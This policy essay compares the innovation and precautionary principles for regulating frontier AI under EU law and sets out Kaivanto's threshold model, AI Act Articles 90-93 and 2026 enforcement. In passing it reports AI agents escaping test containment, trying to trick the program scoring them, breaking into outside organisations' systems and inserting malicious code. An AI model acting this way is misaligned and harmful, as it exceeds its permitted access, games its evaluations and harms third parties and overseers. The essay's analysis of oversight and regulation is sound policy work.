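A precautionary measure is easier to defend when it sacrifices less, so people who disagree about restricting frontier AI argue a great deal about how much restrictions would sacrifice. Defenders of the innovation principle think regulators routinely underestimate these losses. The European version of the principle is that lawmakers should assess and weigh a rule's effect on innovation whenever they legislate. Some American writers use the same name for a much stronger idea, that governments should normally allow new technologies and deal with problems as they appear.

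### From a chief executives' letter to a Commission tool

The innovation principle came from the European Risk Forum, which supporters call a think tank and critics a lobby group. In October 2013 the chief executives of twelve companies proposed it in a letter to the presidents of the Commission, the European Council and the European Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Looking for real transparency* (2013) lists the companies, which included BASF, Bayer, Dow Chemical, IBM Europe, Novartis, Philips and Syngenta. Bayer and Syngenta had recently gone to court over the EU's restrictions on neonicotinoid insecticides. The executives complained that Europe was replacing balance with "a simple reliance on the precautionary principle", and they wanted lawmakers to take full account of innovation "whenever precautionary legislation is under consideration".

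BASF's chairman, Kurt Bock, described the proposal as modest. In the World Economic Forum's *Does Europe dare to innovate?* (2014), he wrote that precaution should come first where there is real danger, and that the innovation principle would not mean supporting innovation without regard to its effect on health or the environment.

According to Leonard's *The Innovation Principle* (2016), a second letter followed in 2014 from 22 chief executives whose companies employed 1.5 million people. A year later, BusinessEurope's *Better Framework for Innovation* (2015), a joint statement with the Forum and the European Round Table of Industrialists, broadened the idea to cover every policy or regulatory proposal, not just precautionary ones. The three groups wanted the impact on innovation "fully assessed and addressed". They also proposed that officials use a checklist to compare the risks of a new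 product with those of the alternatives, including the risks of not innovating.

"Assessed" is clear enough, but "addressed" could mean anything from noting a lost benefit to removing every obstacle.

The EU institutions adopted the milder meaning. Renda and Simonelli (2019), in *Study supporting the interim evaluation of the innovation principle*, report that the Council, where national ministers sit, supported the principle in May 2016. The Commission added it to the manual that officials follow when assessing the likely effects of a new law, where it is now Tool #22. According to the European Commission's *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation*, officials should consult innovative companies, look for effects on research, and consider flexible designs such as rules that expire or regulatory sandboxes. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a product under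 real conditions, sometimes with a temporary exemption from the rules.

Until 2020 the Commission also offered "innovation deals", voluntary agreements to find out whether an EU rule was blocking a product. Only two were completed, on reusing electric-car batteries and on treating waste water.

The innovation principle became controversial when it appeared in draft legislation. According to GMWatch's *Big business circles EU's consumer protections*, the draft rules for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, promoted the principle's "continued application". In *Precautionary principle under attack* (2018), the consumer organisation BEUC asked lawmakers to delete the reference, complaining that the principle was defined only in a footnote to a Commission paper. Some members of Parliament tried at the last minute to remove it before a vote in December 2018. Even if they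 failed, a mention in a law on research funding would not give the principle the rank of a Treaty article.

### Legal status and the charge of lobbying

The precautionary principle is written into an EU treaty article, and EU courts call it a general principle of law. The innovation principle has no comparable standing. A civil-society statement published by Prescrire (2019), a French medical journal, objected that neither the treaties nor the Court of Justice had defined it. Renda and Simonelli, who evaluated it for the Commission and were much more sympathetic, also found no clear legal basis and no widely accepted definition.

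The Berlin law professor Calliess argues that an implicit innovation principle can be derived partly from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects scientific freedom, the freedom to choose an occupation, and property, including intellectual property. The method is reasonable, since the Court of First Instance also derived a general principle of precaution from several separate clauses. But a court would have to accept the argument, and these rights are not absolute. They protect a company only against disproportionate interference, which EU law already prohibits.

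EU law already requires authorities to consider lost benefits, under Article 191(3) TFEU and the fipronil judgment. The mild European version of the innovation principle therefore adds little to the law on precaution, except a reminder that those benefits include new products.

Critics see the innovation principle as a tool for industry lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Innovation principle trap* (2018) describes the European Risk Forum as a platform for chemical, tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and cites released documents as evidence that they used the principle against EU safety laws. The campaign group's *Finnish Presidency dedicates High-Level Conference to "innovation principle" pushed by corporate lobbies* (2019) argues that the principle gives business more leverage early in decision-making. Greens/EFA's *The innovation principle is a regulatory trojan horse from the industry*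 traces the idea to the German chemical industry association and objects to its vagueness.

The critics are right about where the principle came from, but its origin does not show how officials use it. They usually skip the assessment it calls for, so it has not given the companies the veto they may have hoped for. *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle* (Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues, 2026) examined 219 impact assessments from 2020 to 2025. Only 40 of them, or 18%, explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation, and most of those did not quantify them. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board had reported 35% for 2017 and 2018.

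However, a count of published assessments cannot detect proposals that officials weakened or abandoned before writing an assessment. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks lobbyists gain most at this stage.

### Ten objections to precaution for AI

The fullest application of the argument to AI is *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. They use the stronger American version of the innovation principle. They argue that government should encourage innovations and regulate them only where markets, courts and existing laws will not be enough, because most innovations are beneficial and their risks are modest and reversible.

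They also argue against a stronger principle than the EU's. They define precaution as a duty on innovators to prove that a technology will do no harm, a version that the Court of First Instance refused to adopt in Pfizer. They make an exception for nuclear power, where they think precaution makes sense because a mistake could be catastrophic. So their disagreement with advocates of precaution for frontier AI is partly a factual one about whether AI's risks are more like those of nuclear power or those of delivery robots.

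Most of the ten claims are about what people lose when AI is slower to develop, less accurate or less widely used. Castro and McLaughlin mention Deep Patient, a system trained on the records of 700,000 patients that predicted diseases well but could not explain its predictions. A law that required explanations might have kept it out of hospitals. In another example, 20 lawyers averaged 92 minutes to review five contracts with 85% accuracy, while software took 26 seconds and reached 94%. A right to human review would remove much of that advantage.

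These are real losses, but the examples are of narrow systems whose mistakes people can find and correct. They have little bearing on a duty to test whether a frontier model can help people make biological weapons. One example supports careful regulation. Castro and McLaughlin praise California for requiring a driver behind the wheel of self-driving test cars in 2014 and dropping the requirement in 2018 as the technology improved. The requirement was a provisional measure that the authorities reviewed when they had better evidence, much as the Commission's 2000 guidance recommends.

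The general claim is stronger now that frontier models find software flaws for defenders as well as attackers, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox suggest. Delaying a new model could therefore leave some systems exposed for longer. This is a good reason to keep testing short, but it would justify abandoning the tests only if the expected benefit of releasing the model weeks earlier exceeded the harm the tests prevent.

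**Speculative harms.** Castro and McLaughlin recall that campaigners warned that radio chips would turn American passports into "terrorist beacons". The United States added the chips, and the feared tracking did not happen. They also say that bans on genetically modified crops raised food prices despite a scientific consensus that the crops are safe. They call the idea that AI threatens civilisation nonsense, and quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who gave the Terminator scenario "no chance".

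Past false alarms are a reason to require evidence, as EU law does, but they don't show whether the next alarm is false. The history of asbestos would bias people the other way, toward believing alarms too readily. The Hugging Face attack has since weakened this group of claims. Nobody has permanently lost control of an AI system, but the claim that there is "no chance" of it is now harder to defend.

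**Competitiveness.** Supporters of the innovation principle also claim that precaution weakens a country's economy and security. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act* (2025) warn that too much precaution will slow AI adoption in Europe and leave it more vulnerable to China.

Europe has fallen behind, since American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models. Precaution is a weak explanation for this, because the gap was already wide when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and those duties apply to American companies that sell in Europe as much as to European ones. The claim is still plausible as a warning about future rules, because a strict rule could hurt Europeans if foreign developers launched their models late in Europe or not at all.

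Castro and McLaughlin want policymakers to wait and design targeted solutions if problems occur. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, similarly recommends rules for particular applications of large language models instead of general rules, because people use these models for so many purposes.

Waiting works reasonably well when people survive the harm, notice it and can undo it. AISI, for example, could tighten its controls after its own agents had acted against outsiders. But it works badly for an engineered pandemic, and also once a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, since no regulator can recall every copy. The EU has further weakened the argument for waiting since 2019 by withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive, which leaves victims with less help from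 the courts than the Commission had planned.

Some opponents of precautionary regulation accept that regulators should not always wait before acting. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) bases the decision to block a technology that might cause a catastrophe of unknown probability on whether "waiting and learning" is still prudent. It also requires comparing the worst case of releasing the technology with the worst case of withholding it. A supporter of precaution could accept almost all of this and still disagree about when waiting stops being prudent.

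### Draghi, the digital omnibus and the Innovation Act

European politicians now make the case mostly in terms of competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, shaped this argument with *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission. The Commission concludes from it that inconsistent and restrictive regulations hinder innovative companies at every stage of their growth.

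Draghi explicitly criticized many EU digital laws for taking a precautionary approach, and gave the AI Act's compute threshold for general-purpose models as an example. But he put more emphasis on simplification as a remedy than on the innovation principle. He also blamed Europe's weak growth on expensive energy, fragmented markets and low investment, which no change to the AI Act would fix.

The digital omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties cover systems for uses such as recruitment, not the testing of frontier models under Article 55. The omnibus also tightened the Act by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The Commission had proposed it as a simplification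 of the AI rules, under a title that mentions neither the innovation principle nor the precautionary principle.

The European Innovation Act is less advanced. The Commission says it has committed to propose the Act, which would include a standard legal definition of regulatory sandboxes and basic principles for running them. Its description mentions neither the precautionary principle nor the innovation principle, although the same account says the Commission's life sciences strategy would use the innovation principle. ITIF wants that principle to guide all EU digital regulation, with an Office of Innovation Review to argue for it inside the EU. If lawmakers wrote ITIF's proposal into the Act, the innovation principle would gain a basis in legislation, though the Treaty would still outrank it.

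### What caution has cost

Opponents of precaution often cite lists of scares that came to nothing. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked such lists in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*. They collected 88 alleged false alarms and asked in each case whether a government had regulated a risk that later proved not to exist.

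Only four cases qualified: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or no government had acted on the alarm. The four mistakes did mainly economic harm, but the swine flu vaccinations also caused some deaths.

The 88 cases are alleged mistakes, not a sample of all precautionary measures, so the figure of about 5% is not an error rate for precaution. Deciding whether a question is settled also takes judgment, and the publisher favours precaution. More importantly for AI, the review cannot count products that companies never invented because they feared regulation, or measure the benefits those products would have brought. It is still good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms.

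James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues tested a different assumption, that Europe is more cautious than the United States. For *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), they listed almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 at random, and scored which side regulated each more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average. They found some evidence that Europe became modestly more precautionary relative to the United States from about 1990, but for most risks the relative strictness of the two sides did not change.

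Random selection makes this comparison more reliable than one based on famous disputes, such as the one over hormones in beef. The scores measure how strict the rules were, not what they cost or whether they worked, and they end in 2004, long before anyone regulated AI models. For the period they cover, they are evidence against the claim that a cautious European temperament explains Europe's position in technology.

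The 2019 study by Renda and Simonelli comes closest to examining whether an explicit innovation principle helps. It covered EU policymaking in 2017 and 2018, but only the impact-assessment tool and the innovation deals, not foresight. They found that the principle had so far done little to make EU law friendlier to innovation, partly because few officials knew about it or had the skills to apply it. They also cited a 2014 study by Renda and Jacques Pelkmans that largely rejected the idea that regulation is an obstacle to innovation. Well-designed rules can push companies towards products that society needs.

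The principle was very new in 2019, so its small effect then proves little. The 2026 follow-up is stronger evidence, because Renda and colleagues still considered most of the earlier recommendations relevant. Neither evaluation is fully independent, since Renda led both and the Commission department that manages the principle commissioned them. But that department had no obvious reason to want a lukewarm result.

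### One calculation for both principles

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the mild versions of both principles are compatible. He uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a noisy signal must be to justify acting on it. The mild precautionary principle draws attention to the mistake of allowing a harmful technology, and the mild innovation principle to the mistake of restricting a harmless one. A regulator who weighs the consequences of both mistakes therefore satisfies both principles.

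Suppose tests give each AI model a danger score. Harmless models score 0 on average and dangerous ones score $d'$, with the same spread of 1 around each average. The larger $d'$ is, the better the tests separate the two groups. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $G$ the cost of wrongly restricting a harmless model, and $L$ the cost of wrongly allowing a dangerous one. The ratio of the expected costs is

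$$R = \frac{(1-p)\,G}{p\,L}.$$

Kaivanto's solution, in this notation, is to restrict a model if it scores above

$$x^{*} = \frac{\ln R}{d'} + \frac{d'}{2}.$$

As $L$ grows, $R$ shrinks and the threshold falls, so weaker signs of danger are enough to justify a restriction. The illustrative figures below assume a 1% probability of danger and set the harm from wrongly restricting a harmless model at 100.

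| Cost of allowing a dangerous model | Power of the tests ($d'$) | Threshold score | Harmless models restricted | Dangerous models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 5.1 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 9,900 | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 990,000 | 1 | −4.1 | Almost all | Almost all |
| 990,000 | 4 | 0.85 | 20% | 99.9% |

In the top row, the regulator should allow nearly every model whatever the tests find, which Kaivanto calls a green light. In the third row, it should restrict nearly every model, a red light. Between these extremes, the decision depends on the test results, and he recommends an amber light, which means waiting and monitoring. The last row has the same enormous loss as the third, but the regulator can allow most harmless models because the tests are much better. People who dislike restrictions therefore have a strong reason to fund better safety tests.

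The calculation applies to one measure at a time, because a ban and a testing requirement have different costs. If a measure would create new dangers, the regulator includes them, which weakens the case for a red light. If several measures justify a red light, the regulator picks the one with the best balance of overall benefits and costs.

Regulatory sandboxes fit this scheme. A trial with few users and a fixed end date limits how much damage a dangerous product can do, which keeps the decision in the amber range. The regulator also learns more about the product during the trial, so $d'$ rises. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 required every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other member states, by August 2026.

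Kaivanto thinks a sandbox could cover a particular application of a frontier model but not the model itself. A regulator can list the likely mistakes of a tool that reads medical scans, but a general-purpose model has too many possible uses, including malicious ones, for a regulator to do the same. Some of these models can also run on a local computer and be moved across borders easily.

### Harm that cannot be undone

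The model is consistent, but several of its assumptions fail or become doubtful when the harm is irreversible.

The calculation requires every loss to be finite and comparable with ordinary benefits. Kaivanto sees this as a condition of rational choice, and classes refusing ever to trade off a value as part of the strong versions of both principles. A regulator could count human extinction as a very large finite loss. But people who picked different figures would get different answers, and the calculation provides no way to choose between the figures. Kaivanto admits that interest groups would fight over them.

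The formula also needs a value for $p$, because it treats scientific uncertainty as a probability. But people usually invoke precaution about a permanent loss of control because nobody can reliably estimate its probability. The threshold is especially sensitive to $p$ when $p$ is very small. In the second row of the table, cutting $p$ from 1% to 0.01% would raise the threshold from 0.5 to about 5.1, enough to turn an amber light green. A regulator with only a rough range for $p$ may not know which light to show.

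The danger score is another difficulty. Measuring how well a test separates harmless from dangerous models requires testing examples of both, and nobody has an example of a system that permanently escaped human control. The formula also assumes that models do not manipulate their scores, but some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to trick the program that scored them.

Kaivanto accounts for irreversibility by adding the extra value of waiting to the loss from wrongly allowing a harmful product. He draws on 1974 work by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about building on wilderness. A society that waits can still build later if the land turns out to have little value, but it cannot restore the wilderness once it has built. He notes that the value of waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. A pause during which nobody improves the tests would not have this value.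 A restriction could also have permanent effects, for instance if a careful developer lost a lead and never regained it, and a regulator should count those effects in the same way.

The case for sandboxes depends on a trial being small enough to limit the damage, as it is for a contract-review tool used by fifty law firms. But if a system might copy itself out of the trial or design a pathogen that spreads, the number of victims has little to do with the number of users. The Hugging Face attack began during a test. For such harms, the regulator has to rely on the test's security and would need evidence of it before the trial began.

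## Which measures on frontier AI the principle could support

Advocates of precaution for frontier AI ask for very different things, from better safety reports to a halt in training. Four measures cover most of the range, in rising order of severity:

1. Developers evaluate their models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. Article 55 of the AI Act already requires this for models with systemic risk.
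2. Developers need an authority's approval before they release a model, and they must supply evidence that its risks are acceptable. No EU law requires this for general-purpose models.
3. The Commission restricts one model or takes it off the market, as Article 93 of the AI Act already allows.
4. Nobody may train a model beyond a set level of capability. This would need new legislation.

The table applies the six conditions of the Commission's 2000 guidance, on the assumption that the first three measures address risks supported by good evidence, such as attacks on hospitals or agents that escape supervision, and that the moratorium addresses a permanent loss of control.

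| Condition | Evaluation and incident reports | Prior authorisation | Restriction or withdrawal of one model | Moratorium on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Met. The duties cost little next to the possible harm. | Met if the standard is acceptable risk and only the most capable models need approval. | Met if tests tie the danger to this model and milder fixes are not enough. | Not met in 2026. Nobody has shown that testing and limits on use would fail. |
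| Non-discrimination | Met. The same threshold applies to every provider. | Met if European and foreign developers face the same tests. | Met if the Commission treats equally dangerous models alike. | Doubtful. A cap just above the level of European models would bind only foreign companies. |
| Consistency | Met. Makers of chemicals and medicines have similar duties. | Met. Medicines and pesticides need approval before sale. | Met. The EU restricted neonicotinoids that were already on sale. | Doubtful. EU law usually sets conditions for dangerous research and does not forbid it. |
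| Benefits and costs | Probably met, though no impact assessment compared them. | Open. Approval would also delay models that defenders need. | Open until the Commission compares them for the model in question. | Doubtful. The lost benefits could be very large, and the gain depends on other countries. |
| Review | Met. Companies have to update their assessments. | Met if approvals expire and the tests follow the science. | Met if the decision names the results that would lift it. | Met only if the law states how the moratorium ends. |
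| Responsibility for evidence | Met. The developer runs the tests and the AI Office can check them. | Met. The developer supplies the evidence. | Met. The AI Office evaluates the model and the provider can reply with its own data. | Doubtful. Developers cannot test models that they may not train. |

Evaluation and reporting duties are the easiest to defend because they produce the evidence that the other measures depend on. Their practical weakness is that a developer can only report what it has noticed, and OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack while it was happening.

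Prior authorisation for frontier AI would probably be lawful, because the Court of Justice accepted in *Blaise* that a pesticide company should prove its product safe before selling it. But pesticide companies know which tests to run, whereas there is no accepted test for whether a much more capable AI system would stay under control, so an authority that demanded proof would be asking for zero risk. A narrower authorisation scheme could avoid this problem by requiring test results for cyber and biological risks and, for loss of control, evidence of secure containment and monitoring.

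An authority would also need people who can judge the evidence. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said that models had become harder to evaluate and that the work takes expertise and time, TVN24 reported in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Before the Commission chose them, Zenner (2025) criticised the panel's national quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. The quotas give 48 seats to experts from the EU and four neighbouring countries, whereas Zenner wanted leading specialists regardless of nationality.

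Withdrawing a model requires evidence about that particular model, and the evidence must show that a milder measure would not be enough. AISI ran its Zero Energy test with the models' safeguards off, so the results would support an order to strengthen those safeguards much better than they would support a withdrawal.

### The evidence that Articles 90 to 93 require

The AI Act sets a different threshold for each power over general-purpose models.

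| Article | Power | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel sends the AI Office a formal alert. | "reason to suspect" that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information. | No evidence of danger, but any additional information must be "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model itself. | The information already gathered is "insufficient", or the aim is "to investigate systemic risks" |
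| 93 | The Commission tells the provider to reduce a risk. | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" |
| 93 | The Commission tells the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. | The step must be "necessary and appropriate" |

Under Article 90, the panel need only suspect a risk, but the risk must be specific, as the courts' test also requires. A finding that one model helps novices to recreate a virus would be specific enough, but a warning that AI might somehow end humanity would not.

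Requests for information need less evidence than the courts require for a precautionary measure, which is reasonable because they don't restrict a company's business. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 and request access to it, including its source code. This evaluation would provide the scientific assessment that the courts expect before a restriction.

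"Serious and substantiated concern" is close to the test in the Bayer case, which requires solid evidence that raises reasonable doubts about safety. "Serious" may add a requirement, because the courts have not always required a particular degree of harm. After *Fidenato*, the Commission could not cite the precautionary principle to act on anything less than a serious and substantiated concern.

Article 93 requires "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, but the clause on withdrawal, a much harsher step, does not repeat that threshold. Read literally, the article would let the Commission withdraw a model on weaker evidence than it needs to demand a better safeguard. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, since proportionality requires stronger reasons for stricter measures.

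### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over these providers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which could produce evidence from outside a company's management.

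Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public. Anthropic's incidents were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that Claude had real internet access during cyber evaluations because of a configuration mistake at a testing partner, and that it broke into the systems of three organisations.

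On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. TVN24 quotes Virkkunen as saying that about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, while Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the copyright questions. The recipients included Chinese companies. The AI Office also enclosed guidance on how outside evaluators should test a model.

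Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office sent both companies further, more specific questions about the incidents on 6 November, though Bloomberg dates the Commission's approach to October. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as required, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said that developers did not always know what their agents were doing.

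The scientific panel helped to write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every case of a model breaching containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. At that meeting, on 23 November, the AI Office briefed the panel on its "first enforcement actions", and the members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations and several risks, including loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no alert under Article 90.

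KultureGeek reported that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson for the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

In its first four months, the Commission relied publicly on the power that needs the least evidence. That fits the 2000 guidance, which puts fact-finding before restriction. Some politicians find this approach too slow. Risto Uuk told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement falls short, including on companies' safeguards against losing control of their models.

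### Incidents during testing

The AI Act may not cover the incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models at that stage. Testing "in real world conditions" is not exempt, but lawmakers wrote that phrase for deliberate trials of a system, so it hardly fits an accidental escape.

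A Commission official offered a compromise, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree and think the Act covers only models already on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

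Risk assessment looks like a stronger legal basis. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. If the escaped model was already on sale in Europe, its provider had these duties, and poor containment during a later test could breach them. If the company had never released the model, the Commission would have to treat the escape as equivalent to a release to apply these duties, even though nobody had offered the model to a customer.

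The precautionary principle could favour the broader reading but could not remove the exemption. For models that companies use only internally, an amendment would be safer than a bold interpretation. Jahangir notes that scientific advisers want stronger oversight of such models in Europe. EU law already has a precedent in a 2009 directive on genetically modified micro-organisms, which requires laboratories to assess and contain the risk before they start work, and to obtain consent for the most dangerous work. A similar rule for AI would allow testing but control the conditions.

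### Developers outside the EU

Most frontier developers train their models outside the EU, for example in Californian data centres, where the EU has little direct control over them. A European measure may therefore not be suitable for achieving its aim.

The EU's limited jurisdiction matters more for some measures than for others. When a company evaluates a model for European regulators, people who use the same model elsewhere benefit too. Withdrawing a model from the European market would do less to prevent misuse worldwide. Suppose 20% of a model's users live in the EU and each user is equally likely to misuse it. Withdrawal would then cut misuse by at most 20%, and by less if Europeans reached the model through a foreign connection. Europeans would still be exposed to a pathogen that somebody elsewhere designed with the model's help. Withdrawal would be more suitable against harms that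 depend on local use, such as those from a faulty AI agent in European hospitals.

Defenders of EU action reply that the European market is too large for companies to ignore. Cakirtekin (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that international companies take EU rules into account. The largest American developers have mostly signed the Code of Practice, which gives this argument some support. But events in May 2026, before the Commission's powers applied, are less encouraging. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not yet produced access. Only Britain's AISI had tested Mythos directly. Article 92 now gives the Commission the right to request access, backed by fines, but a company could still avoid this by keeping a model out of Europe.

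A moratorium that applied only in the EU would be the least suitable of the four measures. It would stop European developers, who are mostly behind the frontier, and leave the leaders free to continue. The EU could bar models trained above the limit elsewhere, but companies might give up European sales and carry on training. A moratorium would make more sense as part of an international agreement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen intends to keep seeking an agreement on AI security despite American resistance, and that the EU supports a proposal by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international monitoring body. A shared limit on training could not work without monitoring, though monitoring alone falls far short of such a limit.

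### How much risk may remain

Authorisation and withdrawal both require somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable. Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino studied this question while lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser, 2023) summarises their comparison of two standards for high-risk systems, such as software that assesses university applications. The Commission wanted developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while Parliament wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably" acceptable.

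Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer Parliament's approach. Taken literally, "as far as possible" sets no limit, because a developer can always add one more safeguard. When the Commission applied this standard to medical devices, it left no room for economic considerations. Their survey of industry responses found that companies were unsure where to stop, and the rule seemed to encourage them to hide their cost-benefit reasoning rather than abandon it.

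A reasonableness test brings that reasoning into the open. In a simple version from negligence law, a developer should add a safeguard if

$$B < \Delta p \cdot L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the safeguard, $L$ is the loss from an accident, and $\Delta p$ is how much the safeguard lowers the accident's probability. If €10 million of extra testing cut the probability of a €50 billion cyberattack by 0.1 percentage points, it would save €50 million on average and be worth doing. If it cut the probability by only 0.01 points, the saving would be €5 million and the developer could stop.

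For frontier models, nobody knows $\Delta p$ well enough to rely on the result. A safety margin is a better answer to this uncertainty than "as far as possible", which would impose endless duties where the uncertainty is greatest. The Code of Practice already contains such a margin. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories sort risks into measurable tiers and go ahead with development or release only if the risk is acceptable. They must leave a margin for abilities that appear after testing, for weak test methods and for safeguards that users might get around. If a risk is or may soon become unacceptable, they must respond, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

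Each company in effect authorises itself, because it writes the criteria, applies them and reports the result to the AI Office. Fraser raises a similar objection to technical standards, asking why the companies whose practices define the state of the art should decide which risks to other people are acceptable. Under the Commission's 2000 guidance, that decision is political. The best argument for prior authorisation is probably that a public authority would set the acceptable level of risk, even if developers still ran most of the tests.

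The final AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. That is closer to the Commission's position than to Parliament's. This requirement does not apply to general-purpose models as such, so lawmakers who wanted an authorisation system for frontier AI would have to choose a standard again.

### When a moratorium would end

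A moratorium on training could satisfy the review condition only if the law stated what would end it. If it lasted until developers proved that a loss of control cannot happen, as supporters might want, it would impose the zero-risk standard and become permanent.

Achievable conditions would concern the tools for managing the risk. For example, lawmakers could end the moratorium once

- independent evaluators reliably detect dangerous abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden in test models,
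- containment has held for a year against agents at the current frontier that are trying to break it,
- and developers can show that they detect and stop a runaway agent within a set time.

Lawmakers should also name a body to carry out the research and set a date on which the moratorium expires unless they renew it. Researchers could do most of this work on existing models, which partly answers the objection that a ban on training would prevent learning.

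The limit would need regular review. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until somebody has trained it, so a law would probably have to use a substitute for capability, such as training compute. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed limit would gradually become less effective. If the amount halved every year, a limit of $10^{26}$ operations would have to fall to $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ after two years to have the same effect.

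### What the Commission says about pace and loss of control

The Commission has not proposed a moratorium. On 25 August 2026 Virkkunen told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considers a loss of human control over AI one of the most serious security risks. According to Cakirtekin, she said the technology was advancing so fast that "safeguards are indispensable" and pointed to the AI Act's requirements for continuous risk assessment. Cakirtekin's account does not mention the precautionary principle. Jahangir reports that in October Virkkunen repeatedly said the Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

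Von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), delivered in September, opened by linking the "dizzying speed of change and technology" to worries about jobs, livelihoods and democracy. Uuk told Jahangir that the Commission president also described agents escaping their environments and inserting malicious code, and warned that more capable models could allow hacking on an unprecedented level. She mentioned the possibility of systems that improve themselves. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), an official summary of the speech, quotes her as saying that Europe must address AI's risks to unlock its possibilities.

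Neither Uuk's account nor the official summary mentions precaution. The politicians' reasoning is compatible with the principle, since both want safeguards against harms that nobody can yet measure, but they justify those safeguards by citing recent incidents, existing law and the need for trust. The summary also includes a promise to bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", an approach that leaves the decision to slow down with the companies.
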